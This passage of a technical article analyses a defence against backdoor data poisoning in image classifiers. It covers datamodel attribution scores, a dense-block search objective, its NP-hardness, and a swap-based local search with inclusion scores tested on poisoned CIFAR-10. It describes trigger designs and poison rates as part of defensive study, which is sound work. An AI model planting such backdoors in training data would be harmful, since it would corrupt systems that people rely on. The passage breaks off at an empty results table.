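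The formal assumption concerns the same part of the curve. Let *p* be the number of poisoned examples and *α* the fraction of the data in each random subset. For every other feature *φ* that appears in exactly *p* training examples, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that

$$s_{\text{trigger}}(\alpha p) \;\geq\; s_{\phi}(\alpha p) + \delta$$

for some gap *δ* greater than zero.

They justify this with the mean value theorem. Without any poison the trigger should not work, so *g*(0) is low. With all the poison it should work well, so *g(p)* is high. The strengths *s*(0), *s*(1), …, *s*(*p* − 1) add up to *g(p)* − *g*(0), so their average is

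$$\frac{g(p) - g(0)}{p},$$

and at least one of them must be as large as this average. An attacker who keeps every *s(k)* small also keeps the total small, and then the backdoor doesn't work.

This shows that the trigger is strong for some value of *k*, but not necessarily at *k* = *αp*. With 500 poisoned examples, the invented curve used earlier, *g(k)* = 6 − 10e<sup>−*k*/50</sup>, has an average strength of 0.02. The first poisoned example adds about 0.2, but at *k* = 250 one more adds only 0.0013, a fifteenth of the average. Khaddaj and colleagues ran into this problem when they poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 and solved it by using smaller subsets.

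The claim that *g*(0) is low also depends on the type of attack. The function *g* measures the output on the poisoned training images, using their dataset labels. A horse labeled "0" starts with a very low margin because only the trigger connects the image to that label. In a clean-label attack, the model may classify the image correctly without relying on the trigger, so the margin has less room to rise. Even so, Khaddaj and colleagues found that the margins of poisoned images rose with the amount of poison in their clean-label experiments too.

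The argument has a different gap when the attack uses weakened triggers. The defender measures strength on training images, which contain the weak versions, but the attacker's success depends on the strong version. High success on the finished model therefore does not guarantee a steep rise in *g*.

Even a strong trigger may not dominate everything else a model has learned. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) studies detectors that have only the trained model and no training data. Many of these compute a number for each class, such as the largest margin that any input can achieve, and suspect a backdoor if one class stands out. Some classes stand out naturally because they have very distinctive features, which causes false alarms in clean models. With little poison, the trigger's contribution can also be too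 small to stand out. This evidence is indirect, because these numbers don't measure *s(k)*. The paper improves several detectors by using a small set of clean images to suppress each class's natural features before comparing the classes.

Khaddaj and colleagues answer the objection that a natural feature might be stronger than the planted one. They argue that such a feature would itself make a better trigger than the attacker's, so a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. This is persuasive if the aim is to find whatever makes the model easiest to manipulate, but less helpful to a defender who wants to remove the poison. If tennis balls were the stronger feature, for example, deleting every image of them from ImageNet would damage the model and leave any planted examples in place.

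Their experimental test of the assumption doesn't settle this either. They used the true list of poisoned images to estimate the trigger's effect on each training image, and ranked the images by that effect. In seven of eight experiments, the poisoned images ranked above the clean ones with an AUROC of at least 97%. In the eighth, the 5% poison experiment mentioned above, the AUROC rose from 60.9% to 99.3% when they used the smaller subsets. The trigger therefore acts mainly on images that contain it. But the test measured only the trigger's effect, so it can't show that the trigger is stronger than every other feature.

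### From attribution scores to feature strength

Computing *s(k)* directly requires knowing which examples have the feature, and for the trigger, this is what the defender is trying to find out. Datamodels let the defender estimate the strength of any candidate set from a single attribution matrix, without training more models.

Let *v* be a list of *n* zeros and ones that marks a candidate set of *p* examples, and let **1** be a list of *n* ones. The datamodel for example *z* predicts its output by adding up the weights *w<sub>z</sub>* of the examples in a training subset. Consider random subsets of *αn* examples that contain exactly *k* members of the candidate set. Each member is in the subset with probability *k*/*p*, and each other example with probability (*αn* − *k*)/(*n* − *p*). The average prediction is therefore

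$$\frac{k}{p}\, v^\top w_z \;+\; \frac{\alpha n - k}{n - p}\, (\mathbf{1} - v)^\top w_z .$$

Increasing *k* by one changes this by

$$h(v)^\top w_z = \frac{1}{p}\, v^\top w_z \;-\; \frac{1}{n-p}\, (\mathbf{1} - v)^\top w_z ,$$

which is the average weight of the examples inside the set minus the average weight of those outside it. As in the earlier example with four images, the subtraction is there because the subsets have a fixed size.

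Averaging this difference over all *z* in the set gives an estimate of the feature's strength. Lemma 1 in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* bounds the error:

$$\left| \, s(\alpha p) - \frac{1}{p} \sum_{z \in \Phi} h(v)^\top w_z \, \right| \;\leq\; C \sqrt{\varepsilon}\; n^{1/4}.$$

Here *ε* is the datamodels' mean squared error in predicting outputs across random subsets, after averaging out the randomness of training, and *C* is a constant.

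The factor *n*<sup>1/4</sup> comes from a worst-case argument. A datamodel can be accurate on average and still do badly on the few subsets that contain exactly *αp* members of the set. With 50,000 training examples, 750 of them poisoned, a random half contains exactly 375 poisoned examples about 2.9% of the time. If all the datamodel's error fell on those subsets, their mean squared error would be 34*ε*, a typical error of 5.8√*ε*. The strength is the difference between two averages, one over subsets with 375 poisoned examples and one over subsets with 376, so its error could reach about 11.7√*ε*, which corresponds to *C* ≈ 0.78.

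A defender can reduce *ε* by training more models, but some error remains even with the best linear datamodel. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) splits any function of the training subset into a constant, the separate effects of single examples, and the interactions of pairs, triples and larger groups. The best linear datamodel captures the first two parts, so its squared error equals the combined size of the interactions. In the paper's experiments on 1,000 test images, the linear fit was good where the model was confidently right or wrong and worse where the margin was close to zero. A trigger that only just works could therefore be harder to measure than one that works reliably.

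### The block objective

If the trigger is the strongest feature, the defender can look for the set with the highest estimated strength. In the attribution matrix *W*, column *j* is the datamodel of example *j*. Adding up the columns in the candidate set gives *Wv*, so the total to maximise is

$$h(v)^\top W v = \frac{1}{p}\, v^\top W v \;-\; \frac{1}{n-p}\, (\mathbf{1} - v)^\top W v .$$

The term *v*<sup>⊤</sup>*Wv* appears twice, with a combined coefficient of 1/*p* + 1/(*n* − *p*) = *n*/(*p*(*n* − *p*)). Taking this factor outside gives

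$$h(v)^\top W v = \frac{n}{p(n-p)} \left( v^\top W v \;-\; \frac{p}{n}\, \mathbf{1}^\top W v \right).$$

For a fixed *p* the factor in front is a positive constant and does not affect which set wins. The defender can therefore maximise

$$v^\top W v \;-\; \frac{p}{n}\, \mathbf{1}^\top W v .$$

The first term sums the scores whose row and column both belong to the set. It is large when members of the set support one another. The second term is the expected sum over the same columns for *p* randomly chosen rows. It removes the advantage of examples that receive high scores from everything.

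Because every entry of *v* is 0 or 1, each entry equals its own square. This allows the second term to go into the matrix as well:

$$v^\top \left( W - \mathrm{diag}\!\left( \frac{p}{n}\, \mathbf{1}^\top W \right) \right) v .$$

The defender subtracts *p*/*n* times each column's total from that column's diagonal entry, then searches for the dense block, which is the block of *p* examples with the largest sum.

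In their experiments, Khaddaj and colleagues found, as expected, that poisoned examples generally had higher scores on one another than on clean examples. These scores were also generally higher than those of clean examples on each other.

Lemma 2 gives a condition under which the poisoned examples are the only best set. Lemma 1 shows that the estimated strength of any set is close to its true strength. So if the trigger's true strength exceeds every rival's by more than the combined errors of the two estimates, its estimated strength will also be the highest.

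### A matrix with six examples

Suppose a training set has six examples. An attacker has poisoned 1, 2 and 3, while 4 and 5 are two photographs of the same scene. Example 6 has nothing to do with the others. The attribution matrix is:

| Effect of ↓ on → | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** (poisoned) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** (poisoned) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
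| **3** (poisoned) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** (near-duplicate) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **5** (near-duplicate) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **6** (unrelated) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest single scores belong to the near-duplicates, so a defender who just looked for high scores would suspect the wrong examples.

If the defender knows there are three poisoned examples, the block objective gives the right answer. The block for {1, 2, 3} contains six scores of 3, a total of 18. Its columns also add up to 18, and *p*/*n* is one half, so the objective is 18 − 9 = 9. The next-best set is {4, 5, 6}, whose objective is 8 − 4 = 4.

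If the defender guesses that there are only two poisoned examples, the natural pair {4, 5} scores higher than any poisoned pair. The natural pair has a block sum of 8 and a correction of 8/3, for an objective of 5.33. Any two of the poisoned examples have a block sum of 6. Their columns add up to 12 because the third poisoned example also supports them, so the correction is 4 and the objective is only 2.

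Guessing *p* too high is less harmful here. When *p* = 4, the best set is {1, 2, 3, 6}, which has an objective of 18 − 12 = 6, so the defender flags all the poisoned examples and one harmless one.

We can't tell which size is correct from the strengths, because the features at *p* = 3 and *p* = 2 are equally strong and differ only in their number of examples. At *p* = 3, each poisoned example receives an average score of 2 from the set (3, 3 and a zero on the diagonal) and nothing from outside. At *p* = 2, each near-duplicate receives a 4 and a zero, which also average 2.

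The number of scores in a block grows with the square of its size, so a pair of near-duplicates in a real dataset is unlikely to have a higher total score than a large set of poisoned examples. Suppose 750 poisoned examples each score 1 on one another. A block of two natural duplicates and 748 unrelated examples would match their total only if the duplicates scored about 281,000 on each other. But a natural group of 375 images would need scores of only about 4.

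Natural groups can have large effects. Ilyas and colleagues estimated that for each of about half of CIFAR-10 test images, removing a specific set of 250 or fewer training images is enough to cause a misclassification. They also clustered images by their datamodels and found groups that shared clear visual features. A large group of this kind is more likely to be mistaken for the poison than a pair of duplicates is.

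### How accurate the scores would have to be

Lemma 2 requires the gap *δ* between the trigger and every other feature to satisfy

$$\delta \;>\; 2\,p\,C \sqrt{\varepsilon}\; n^{1/4}.$$

For 50,000 training examples and 750 poisoned ones, *n*<sup>1/4</sup> is about 14.95, so the condition is *δ* > 22,430 *C*√*ε*. With *C* = 0.78, as worked out above, this becomes roughly *δ* > 17,500√*ε*.

Suppose the 750 poisoned examples together raise the margin by 10. Their average strength is then 10/750, or about 0.013. Suppose also that the trigger is this strong at *k* = 375 and that no other feature has any strength, so *δ* is also 0.013. The condition then requires √*ε* to be below 0.0000008, which means the datamodels would have to predict margins to within less than a millionth of a unit.

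Real datamodels are far less accurate than this requires. In CIFAR-10, the correlation of 0.99 between predicted and actual margins leaves an error of about 14% of the spread in the outputs. If that spread is one unit, √*ε* is 0.14, almost 200,000 times too large.

Part of the problem is a slip between the assumption and the proof. The assumption defines *δ* as a gap between average strengths, but the proof of Lemma 2 uses the gap between strengths summed over all *p* examples, which is *p* times as large. Correcting for this removes the factor *p* from the condition:

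$$\delta \;>\; 2\,C \sqrt{\varepsilon}\; n^{1/4}.$$

In the example, this condition is about *δ* > 23√*ε*, so √*ε* must be below 0.0006. This limit is much looser, but an error of 0.14 would still be around 250 times too large.

The gap itself is also a problem, because another feature can be almost as strong as the trigger. Replacing one of the 750 poisoned examples with an ordinary photograph gives a new set, *Q*. Any yes-or-no rule counts as a feature, so some feature has *Q* as its support. A random member of *Q* added to the training data is poisoned 749 times out of 750, and its effect then shows up on 749 of the 750 outputs in the average. If the poisoned examples and the ordinary photograph don't affect each other, the strength of *Q* is about (749/750)², or 99.7%, of the trigger's.

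The gap *δ* therefore can't be more than about 0.27% of the trigger's strength, however effective the backdoor is. In the example, that limit is 0.000036, so even the corrected condition requires √*ε* to be below about 0.0000015.

Khaddaj and colleagues note that ideally only "valid" features would be allowed, and say that their results need only minor changes in that case. This restriction could exclude *Q*, which doesn't correspond to anything visible in the images. But the maximisation runs over every set of *p* examples, including *Q*, so an assumption that covers only valid features can't show that the poison set scores higher than *Q*. The defender would also have to restrict the search to valid features, and nobody has a list of them.

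In practice it doesn't matter much if *Q* wins, because it contains 749 of the 750 poisoned examples. A guarantee that the winning set contains most of the poison would be more useful. By the same reasoning as before, a set that is 90% poison and 10% unrelated examples has about 0.9², or 81%, of the trigger's strength. To rule out sets with a smaller share of poison, the combined error of two estimates has to be less than 19% of the trigger's strength. In the example, √*ε* would have to be below about 0.0001, which is still over a thousand times smaller than 0.14.

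These figures are so demanding because the bound allows all of the datamodels' error to fall on subsets with one particular number of poisoned examples. Errors unrelated to that number would largely cancel out in the averages. Khaddaj and colleagues compared the datamodel estimates of the trigger's strength with direct measurements and found a strong linear relationship across the poisoned images. The case for searching for a dense block rests mainly on such experiments, since the guarantee does not apply at the accuracy datamodels actually reach.

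## Why the densest block is hard to find exactly

Even if the attribution scores were accurate enough for the poisoned examples to form the best block, the defender would still have to find it, which means choosing the *p* of the *n* training examples that maximise the block objective.

There are 20 ways to choose three examples from the matrix of six, few enough to check by hand. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 examples from 100, and the number of ways to choose 750 from 50,000 has 1,690 digits.

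The defender usually doesn't know *p* either. The objective's correction for column totals depends on *p*, so each guess at *p* gives a slightly different matrix and requires a new search.

An example's contribution to the objective depends on which others are in the set. If each example had a fixed score, the defender could sort the examples and take the top *p*, however many candidate sets there were. Because contributions vary, even building the set one example at a time can miss the best set. In the six-example matrix with *p* = 3, the best pair to start from is the near-duplicates {4, 5}, with an objective of 4. Adding example 6 leaves the objective at 4, while adding a poisoned example lowers it to 1, so the defender ends up with {4, 5, 6} even though the poisoned set has an objective of 9.

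### Turning a graph into an attribution matrix

A graph is a set of nodes with links between some of the pairs. The densest-*k*-subgraph problem is to find the *k* nodes with the most links among them.

A short construction turns any such graph into an attribution matrix. Create one training example per node, and set the score between two examples to 1 if their nodes have a link and 0 if not. Then add an extra example whose score on each node is minus that node's number of links. Every column now adds up to zero, so the correction in the objective vanishes. For a graph in which A, B and C form a triangle and D has a single link, to C, the matrix is:

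| Effect of ↓ on → | A | B | C | D | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Extra** | −2 | −2 | −3 | −1 | 0 |

The block {A, B, C} sums to 6, twice its number of links, because each link appears once in each direction. Any set that includes the extra example sums to zero or less, because the negative scores at least cancel the links among the other members. So if the graph has any links, the best block of size *k* is the densest set of *k* nodes.

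So a method that quickly solved every block problem would also quickly solve densest-*k*-subgraph. It would then show whether a graph contains a clique of *k* nodes, a group in which every pair has a link, because *k* nodes have *k*(*k* − 1)/2 links only if they form a clique. *Computing Densest k-Subgraph with Structural Parameters* (2022) notes that densest-*k*-subgraph is NP-hard because finding cliques is. An algorithm counts as fast here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists doubt that this is possible.

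NP-hardness means that, unless P = NP, no method can find the densest block quickly in every matrix. A particular matrix may still be easy. For example, if only the poisoned examples had large scores, the defender could find them by adding up each row and sorting the totals. The construction above can also produce matrices that no training process would.

Some broad families of graphs are easier too. *Finding large and small dense subgraphs* cites a method that gets as close to the optimum as desired when *k* is a fixed share of the nodes and the links are a fixed share of all pairs. A poison rate of 1.5% is a fixed share, but the method is for plain graphs, and attribution scores can be negative. The problem remains NP-hard even when no node has more than three links.

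### Choosing rows and columns separately

Khaddaj and colleagues cite *Mining a Sub-Matrix of Maximal Sum* (Branders, Schaus and Dupont, 2017) for the claim that their search is NP-hard. That paper deals with a different problem, in which the chosen rows need not match the chosen columns. Its real data are gene-activity measurements for breast cancer, with genes as rows and samples as columns, and the goal is to find a set of genes that are highly active in a set of samples. The block can also be any size, so the answer is trivial unless some entries are negative. For the six-example matrix, it would be the whole matrix.

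If rows and columns can be chosen separately, the search is smaller, because the best rows for any set of columns are those whose entries in these columns have a positive total. For a matrix with 2,211 genes as rows and 94 samples as columns, a solver has to search only the 2<sup>94</sup> sets of samples. This shortcut doesn't work for the dense block, because choosing its columns also chooses its rows.

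Branders and colleagues prove hardness by a reduction from a problem on graphs with two separate groups of nodes. Their proof doesn't directly cover a block of fixed size with matching rows and columns, but the construction above does. Choosing rows and columns separately would also be wrong for finding poison, because it could return photographs of trucks that strongly affect the model's outputs on cars, while the defender is looking for examples that support one another.

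### Integer programming

Khaddaj and colleagues also tried an exact solver. Integer programming software maximises a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The block objective contains products *v<sub>i</sub>v<sub>j</sub>*, where *v<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if example *i* is in the set and 0 if not. The user has to linearise these products first. A standard way is to replace each product with a new variable *y<sub>ij</sub>* ≥ 0 that satisfies

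$$y_{ij} \le v_i, \qquad y_{ij} \le v_j, \qquad y_{ij} \ge v_i + v_j - 1 .$$

These constraints make *y<sub>ij</sub>* equal to 1 if both examples are in the set and 0 otherwise. A dataset of 50,000 examples would need about 1.25 billion such variables.

The solver temporarily allows fractional values, which gives an upper limit on what any set can achieve. It uses these limits to rule out large groups of sets without checking each one. This works badly when the limit is loose, as it is here. If every *v<sub>i</sub>* is 0.015, they add up to 750, and each *y<sub>ij</sub>* can be as high as 0.015. The fractional solution can then include 1.5% of every positive score and none of the negative ones, whereas a real set of 750 examples contains only about 0.02% of the matrix's entries.

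Gurobi, a commercial solver, took several days per instance on the linearised problem, which Khaddaj and colleagues attribute to the number of variables. Training the networks used to compute the matrix had taken only about a day. Trying ten values of *p* one after another could take a month.

### How close a fast algorithm can get

A defender might settle for a set that is nearly as dense as the best one. For densest-*k*-subgraph, the best guarantee comes from a 2010 algorithm by Bhaskara and colleagues, which finds a set whose number of links is within a factor of about *n*<sup>1/4+ε</sup> of the optimum. The constant *ε* can be as small as desired, but the algorithm takes longer to run as *ε* shrinks. *A Survey on the Densest Subgraph Problem and Its Variants* (2023) describes the earlier progress. For 50,000 nodes, ignoring constants, the factor fell from about 67 for the first algorithm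 in 1993 to 31 for its successor and 15 for the 2010 algorithm.

A factor of 15 is still too weak to help much in finding poison. If unrelated examples contribute nothing, a set with only 194 of the 750 poisoned examples has a fifteenth of the full block's sum.

The problem is much easier when the block's size isn't fixed. *A Linear-Time Approximation Scheme for the Densest Subgraph Problem* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds a subgraph whose number of links per node is as close as desired to the maximum, in time proportional to the size of the graph. The corresponding measure in the six-example matrix is the block's sum divided by its size. The poisoned set scores 18/3 = 6 and the near-duplicates score 8/2 = 4, so the defender would find the poison without knowing *p*.

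But this measure favours large groups. A block of 750 poisoned examples with an average score of 0.5 would get 375, while a class of 5,000 ordinary images with an average of 0.1 would get 500. Negative scores would again be a problem because the algorithm is for plain graphs.

When the block's size is fixed, it is less clear how far a fast algorithm could improve on the factor of 15. Many researchers expect that a factor of some power of *n* is unavoidable, but *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph* (2026) points out that nobody has proved it NP-hard to get within even a factor of 1.001. The known limits all depend on additional assumptions.

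Two of OpenAI's results from October 2026 concern such assumptions. On 6 October the company published an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for the proof checker Lean (Xie 2026, *What the Machine Invented*). The conjecture is about constraints on pairs of variables, where the value of one variable determines the value of the other. It states that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where nearly all the constraints can hold at once from cases where almost none can.

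The proof does not change what we know about densest-*k*-subgraph. *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph* (Manurangsi, 2016; revised 28 October 2026) explains that the conjecture alone implies no limit on approximating this problem. A stronger version would rule out approximation within any constant factor, but it requires small groups of variables to share many constraints with the remaining variables. *Flows in High Degree Places* (November 2026) still treats the related Small Set Expansion Hypothesis as an unproved assumption.

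The other result did remove a known limit. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions on up to three variables each. It stated that the running time must grow at least as fast as 2<sup>*δn*</sup> for some *δ* above zero. On 17 October OpenAI refuted this with an algorithm that takes time

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})} .$$

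Manurangsi had used the hypothesis in 2016 to rule out fast algorithms with a factor of *n*<sup>1/(log log *n*)<sup>*c*</sup></sup> for some constant *c*. The revised paper assumes only that 3SAT cannot be solved in time 2<sup>*n*<sup>1−γ</sup></sup> for any constant *γ* above zero. It rules out the somewhat smaller factor 2<sup>(log *n*)<sup>1−ε</sup></sup>, which still exceeds every constant for large *n*. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proves that the new assumption is equivalent to a hypothesis from 1990 that remains plausible.

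Neither result gives a defender a faster search. The best approximation algorithm is still the one from 2010, and the new 3SAT method does not help at realistic sizes. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) calculates when the proven running time of one version would beat trying all 2<sup>*n*</sup> assignments. For inputs with a bounded number of conditions per variable, this would happen only when the input's size is a number with over a billion binary digits.

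### Blocks hidden in random noise

Worst-case results allow for graphs designed to defeat an algorithm. The more relevant question for a defender may be how easily one can find a block in an otherwise random matrix.

The simplest version is the planted clique problem, in which a coin toss decides each link in a graph of *n* nodes, and then all the missing links among *k* chosen nodes are added. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) explains that the largest natural clique has about 2 log<sub>2</sub> *n* nodes, or 31 when *n* is 50,000. A noticeably larger planted clique is identifiable in principle, but the known fast algorithms need it to have about √*n* nodes, or 224. An exhaustive search would find a planted clique of 100 nodes, but no known fast method would.

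The planted-submatrix model is closer to an attribution matrix. Each score is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, except that the scores of *K* hidden examples on one another have mean *μ*. *Submatrix localization via message passing* (2015) studies the symmetric version with the quantity

$$\lambda = \frac{\mu^2 K^2}{n} .$$

No method, however slow, can find nearly all of the hidden examples unless *λ* exceeds (4*K*/*n*) log(*n*/*K*). Below this threshold, there are so many other sets that some have equally high sums by chance. The paper's fast algorithm requires *λ* > 1/*e*, or about 0.37. It uses message passing, repeatedly updating each example's estimated membership from its scores with the other examples and their current estimates.

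With *n* = 50,000 and *K* = 750, *λ* is 11.25*μ*². The first threshold is 0.06 × log(66.7), or about 0.25, so *μ* must be above 0.15. Message passing needs *μ* above 0.18. The same calculation for smaller attacks gives:

| Poisoned examples | Smallest *μ* for any method | Smallest *μ* for message passing |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.36 |
| 25 | 1.10 | 5.42 |

These thresholds are exact only in the limit of very large matrices, so the numbers are approximate. They suggest that with 750 poisoned examples, the defender loses little by using a fast method. With 25, which matches the poison rate in *Narcissus*, the fast method needs a signal about five times as strong as the theoretical minimum.

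It can be easier to detect that a block exists than to identify its members. With 2,500 hidden examples and *μ* = 0.05, the sum of the matrix would be more than four standard deviations above zero, enough to reveal that something was there. But message passing would need *μ* above about 0.054 to find the examples. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) studies this difference for blocks much larger than √*n*. Over a range of signal strengths, detection is easy, but the best known methods for finding the members take time that grows roughly exponentially with 1/*μ*².

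Detection also has a gap between what any test can achieve and what a fast test can achieve. *Sharp minimax risks and phase transitions in sparse submatrix detection* (2026) shows that in some settings the best test has to examine every candidate block. *Minimax optimal submatrix detection* (2026) establishes how strong the signal must be for any test to work, but leaves open what a fast test can achieve. The evidence for this gap is indirect. Much of it assumes that the planted clique problem is hard, although *Efficient reductions from a Gaussian source with applications to statistical-computational tradeoffs* (2025) instead derives the threshold for fast detection from the threshold for a related matrix problem.

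Real attribution matrices differ from this model in several ways. The regression penalty pushes many datamodel weights to exactly zero, so the background is not bell-shaped noise. The errors are not independent, because the regressions for different columns reuse most of the same trained networks. If the networks trained on a particular image happened to perform well, that image could get inflated scores in many columns. Poisoned examples may also vary in how strongly they support one another.

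A more serious difference is that real data contains natural blocks with high averages. In the model, a block with a high enough average must be the planted one. In CIFAR-10, 750 similar photographs of cars might have an average score of 0.2 on one another, enough to beat a poisoned block with an average of 0.18 if their column corrections were equal. An exact solver would then take days to prove that the block of cars was the densest. A method that returns many good blocks might serve the defender better than one that returns only the best, since the poisoned block could be among them.

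## Local search and the score it gives each example

An exact solver can take days and might still return a block of similar cars. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore use a fast search that can miss the best block. They run it 10,000 times from random starting points and count how often each training example appears in the results. After correcting for block size, they suspect the examples that appear most often.

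### The swap search

Each search looks for a block of a fixed size *k*:

1. Choose *k* training examples at random.
2. Compare every way of swapping one example in the set for one outside it, and make the swap that raises the block objective most.
3. Repeat until no swap raises the objective.

The objective rises with every swap and there are finitely many sets, so the search must end. Khaddaj and colleagues took the idea from a 1970 method by Kernighan and Lin for dividing a graph into two parts with few links between them. The original method can continue through swaps that make the division worse, in case they lead to a better one. Khaddaj and colleagues' simpler version stops at any set that no single swap improves, even if a much better set is two swaps away.

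To find the gain from a swap, let *A* be the current set. For each example *i*, let *c<sub>i</sub>* be its column total in the attribution matrix, and let *t<sub>i</sub>* be the sum of its scores with the members of *A* in both directions:

$$t_i = \sum_{a \in A} (W_{ia} + W_{ai}).$$

Taking *i* out of the set loses *t<sub>i</sub>* but also removes its column correction, (*k*/*n*)*c<sub>i</sub>*. Adding *j* gains *t<sub>j</sub>* and costs (*k*/*n*)*c<sub>j</sub>*. But *t<sub>j</sub>* includes the scores between *j* and *i*, and *i* is no longer in the set. The gain is therefore

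$$\left(t_j - \frac{k}{n} c_j\right) - \left(t_i - \frac{k}{n} c_i\right) - (W_{ij} + W_{ji}).$$

Suppose the search on the six-example matrix has *k* = 3 and starts from {1, 2, 4}, which has an objective of −2. Replacing 4 with 3 gains (12 − 3) − (0 − 2) − 0 = 11 and produces the poisoned set {1, 2, 3}, whose objective is 9. Replacing 1 with 3 instead gains (12 − 3) − (6 − 3) − 6 = 0, because one poisoned example replaces another. Without the last term, the formula would give a gain of 6 for this swap.

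There are *k*(*n* − *k*) possible swaps at each step, or about 32 million for 50,000 examples and *k* = 640. Each takes only a few additions if the program stores all the *t* values. After a swap it updates them with

$$t_a \leftarrow t_a + (W_{aj} + W_{ja}) - (W_{ai} + W_{ia}),$$

which is 50,000 small updates. If 750 of the examples are poisoned, a random set of 640 contains about 10 of them. The search then needs at least 630 swaps to reach a block made up entirely of poison, which means comparing about 20 billion possible swaps. A program can skip most of these by sorting the examples, since the best swap usually replaces one of the weakest members with one of the strongest outsiders.

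### Ten sizes and 1,000 starts

The defender doesn't know how many examples are poisoned, so Khaddaj and colleagues try ten sizes, doubling from 10 to 5,120. Any number in this range is within a factor of about 1.4 of one of these sizes. They run 1,000 searches at each size.

Searches for small blocks tend to find small natural groups. If 1.5% of the data is poisoned, a random set of 10 has an 86% chance of containing no poison. The best-scoring example outside the set is then often a near-duplicate of one of the ten. A random set of 640 already contains about 10 poisoned examples, and any other poisoned example has scores with all of them, while a near-duplicate may match only one example in the set. Large sets therefore favour large groups, including natural ones such as similar photographs of cars.

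Khaddaj and colleagues combine the 10,000 blocks into an inclusion score for each example:

$$s_i = \sum_{k} \frac{1}{k} \sum_{l=1}^{1000} v_i^{k,l},$$

where *v<sub>i</sub><sup>k,l</sup>* is 1 if example *i* is in the block found from start *l* at size *k*, and 0 if not. An appearance in a block of 10 is worth a tenth of a point, and an appearance in a block of 5,120 is worth 1/5,120.

Each block's points therefore sum to one, whatever its size. Without this weighting, the 5,120-example blocks would account for half of all appearances.

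The 10,000 blocks give out 10,000 points, an average of 0.2 for each of the 50,000 training examples. At most 5,000 examples can score 2 or more, so any example with more than 2 points must be in the top 10%.

Suppose the searches find 750 poisoned examples at the four largest sizes but return only natural groups at the six smaller ones. At size 640, each poisoned example gets an average of 1.33 points, because each block holds only 640 of the 750. The three larger sizes add 0.78, 0.39 and 0.20, for a total of 2.7. The typical poisoned example therefore makes the top 10% even though the searches missed the poison at six of the ten sizes. Ten near-duplicates that appeared in every block of size 10 would get 100 points each, but they would fill only 10 of the 5,000 places in the top 10%.

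The inclusion score ignores the objective value of each block. A set where the search got stuck counts as much as the best block of the same size, so a natural group can score well just because many random starts lead to it. The score also doesn't record which examples appeared together, information that could help a defender distinguish between groups.

### The six-example matrix from every start

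The six-example matrix is small enough to run the search from every possible starting point. Examples 1, 2 and 3 are poisoned, 4 and 5 are natural near-duplicates, and 6 is unrelated to the others.

At *k* = 2 there are 15 starting pairs. The nine that contain 4 or 5 all end at {4, 5}, the pair with the highest objective. The other six end at pairs of poisoned examples. If ties are split evenly, each poisoned example appears in four of the final pairs and each near-duplicate in nine.

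At *k* = 3, ten of the 20 starts contain at least two poisoned examples, and all ten lead to the poisoned set {1, 2, 3}. The other ten lead to the natural set {4, 5, 6}, so every example appears ten times. Weighting each appearance by the objective would have separated the two sets, because the poisoned set has an objective of 9 and the natural set has only 4.

At *k* = 4, all 15 starts lead to {1, 2, 3, 6}.

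| Example | Appearances at *k* = 2 | Appearances at *k* = 3 | Appearances at *k* = 4 | Inclusion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each poisoned example | 4 | 10 | 15 | 9.1 |
| Each near-duplicate | 9 | 10 | 0 | 7.8 |
| Unrelated example | 0 | 10 | 15 | 7.1 |

The poisoned examples score highest only because the search included a size larger than the poisoned set. With only *k* = 2 and *k* = 3, the near-duplicates would score 7.8 and the poisoned examples 5.3.

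Example 6 scores almost as high as the near-duplicates because the search must choose a fourth member for the poisoned set. Example 6 has a column total of zero, so adding it does not worsen the result. The same happens on a larger scale in real data. If 750 examples are poisoned, every 5,120-example block contains at least 4,370 clean ones.

### Eight attacks on CIFAR-10

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the method on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, all with a small network, ResNet-9. The four dirty-label experiments combine two triggers with two poison rates. In experiments 5 and 6, which use clean-label attacks, they distorted the images before adding the trigger, as Turner and colleagues had done, but they did not do this in experiments 7 and 8.

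Some triggers were a fixed pattern in the top left corner, such as a black pixel or a 3×3 black square. Others had three parts. Each poisoned training image contained one of the three parts, and the attacker added all three to the test images to strengthen the effect.

The stated poison rates are 1.5% or 5% for experiments 1 to 6, 5% for experiment 7 and 10% for experiment 8. For the clean-label attacks, these seem to be percentages of the target class, which has 5,000 images, rather than of the whole training set. In Khaddaj and colleagues' plots, random halves of the data in experiment 5 contain roughly 30 to 50 poisoned images. This fits a total of 75 (1.5% of the target class) but not 750 (1.5% of the whole training set).

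The table gives two AUROC values for each experiment. One comes from ranking the training images by the trigger's estimated effect on each, using the true list of poisoned images. The other comes from the inclusion scores, which don't use that list. Khaddaj and colleagues then removed the 10% of images with the highest inclusion scores (20% in experiment 2) and trained a new model on the rest.

| Experiment | Attack | Poisoned images | AUROC with true poison list (%) | AUROC of inclusion score (%) | Clean accuracy, before → after (%) | Attack success, before → after (%) |
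|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
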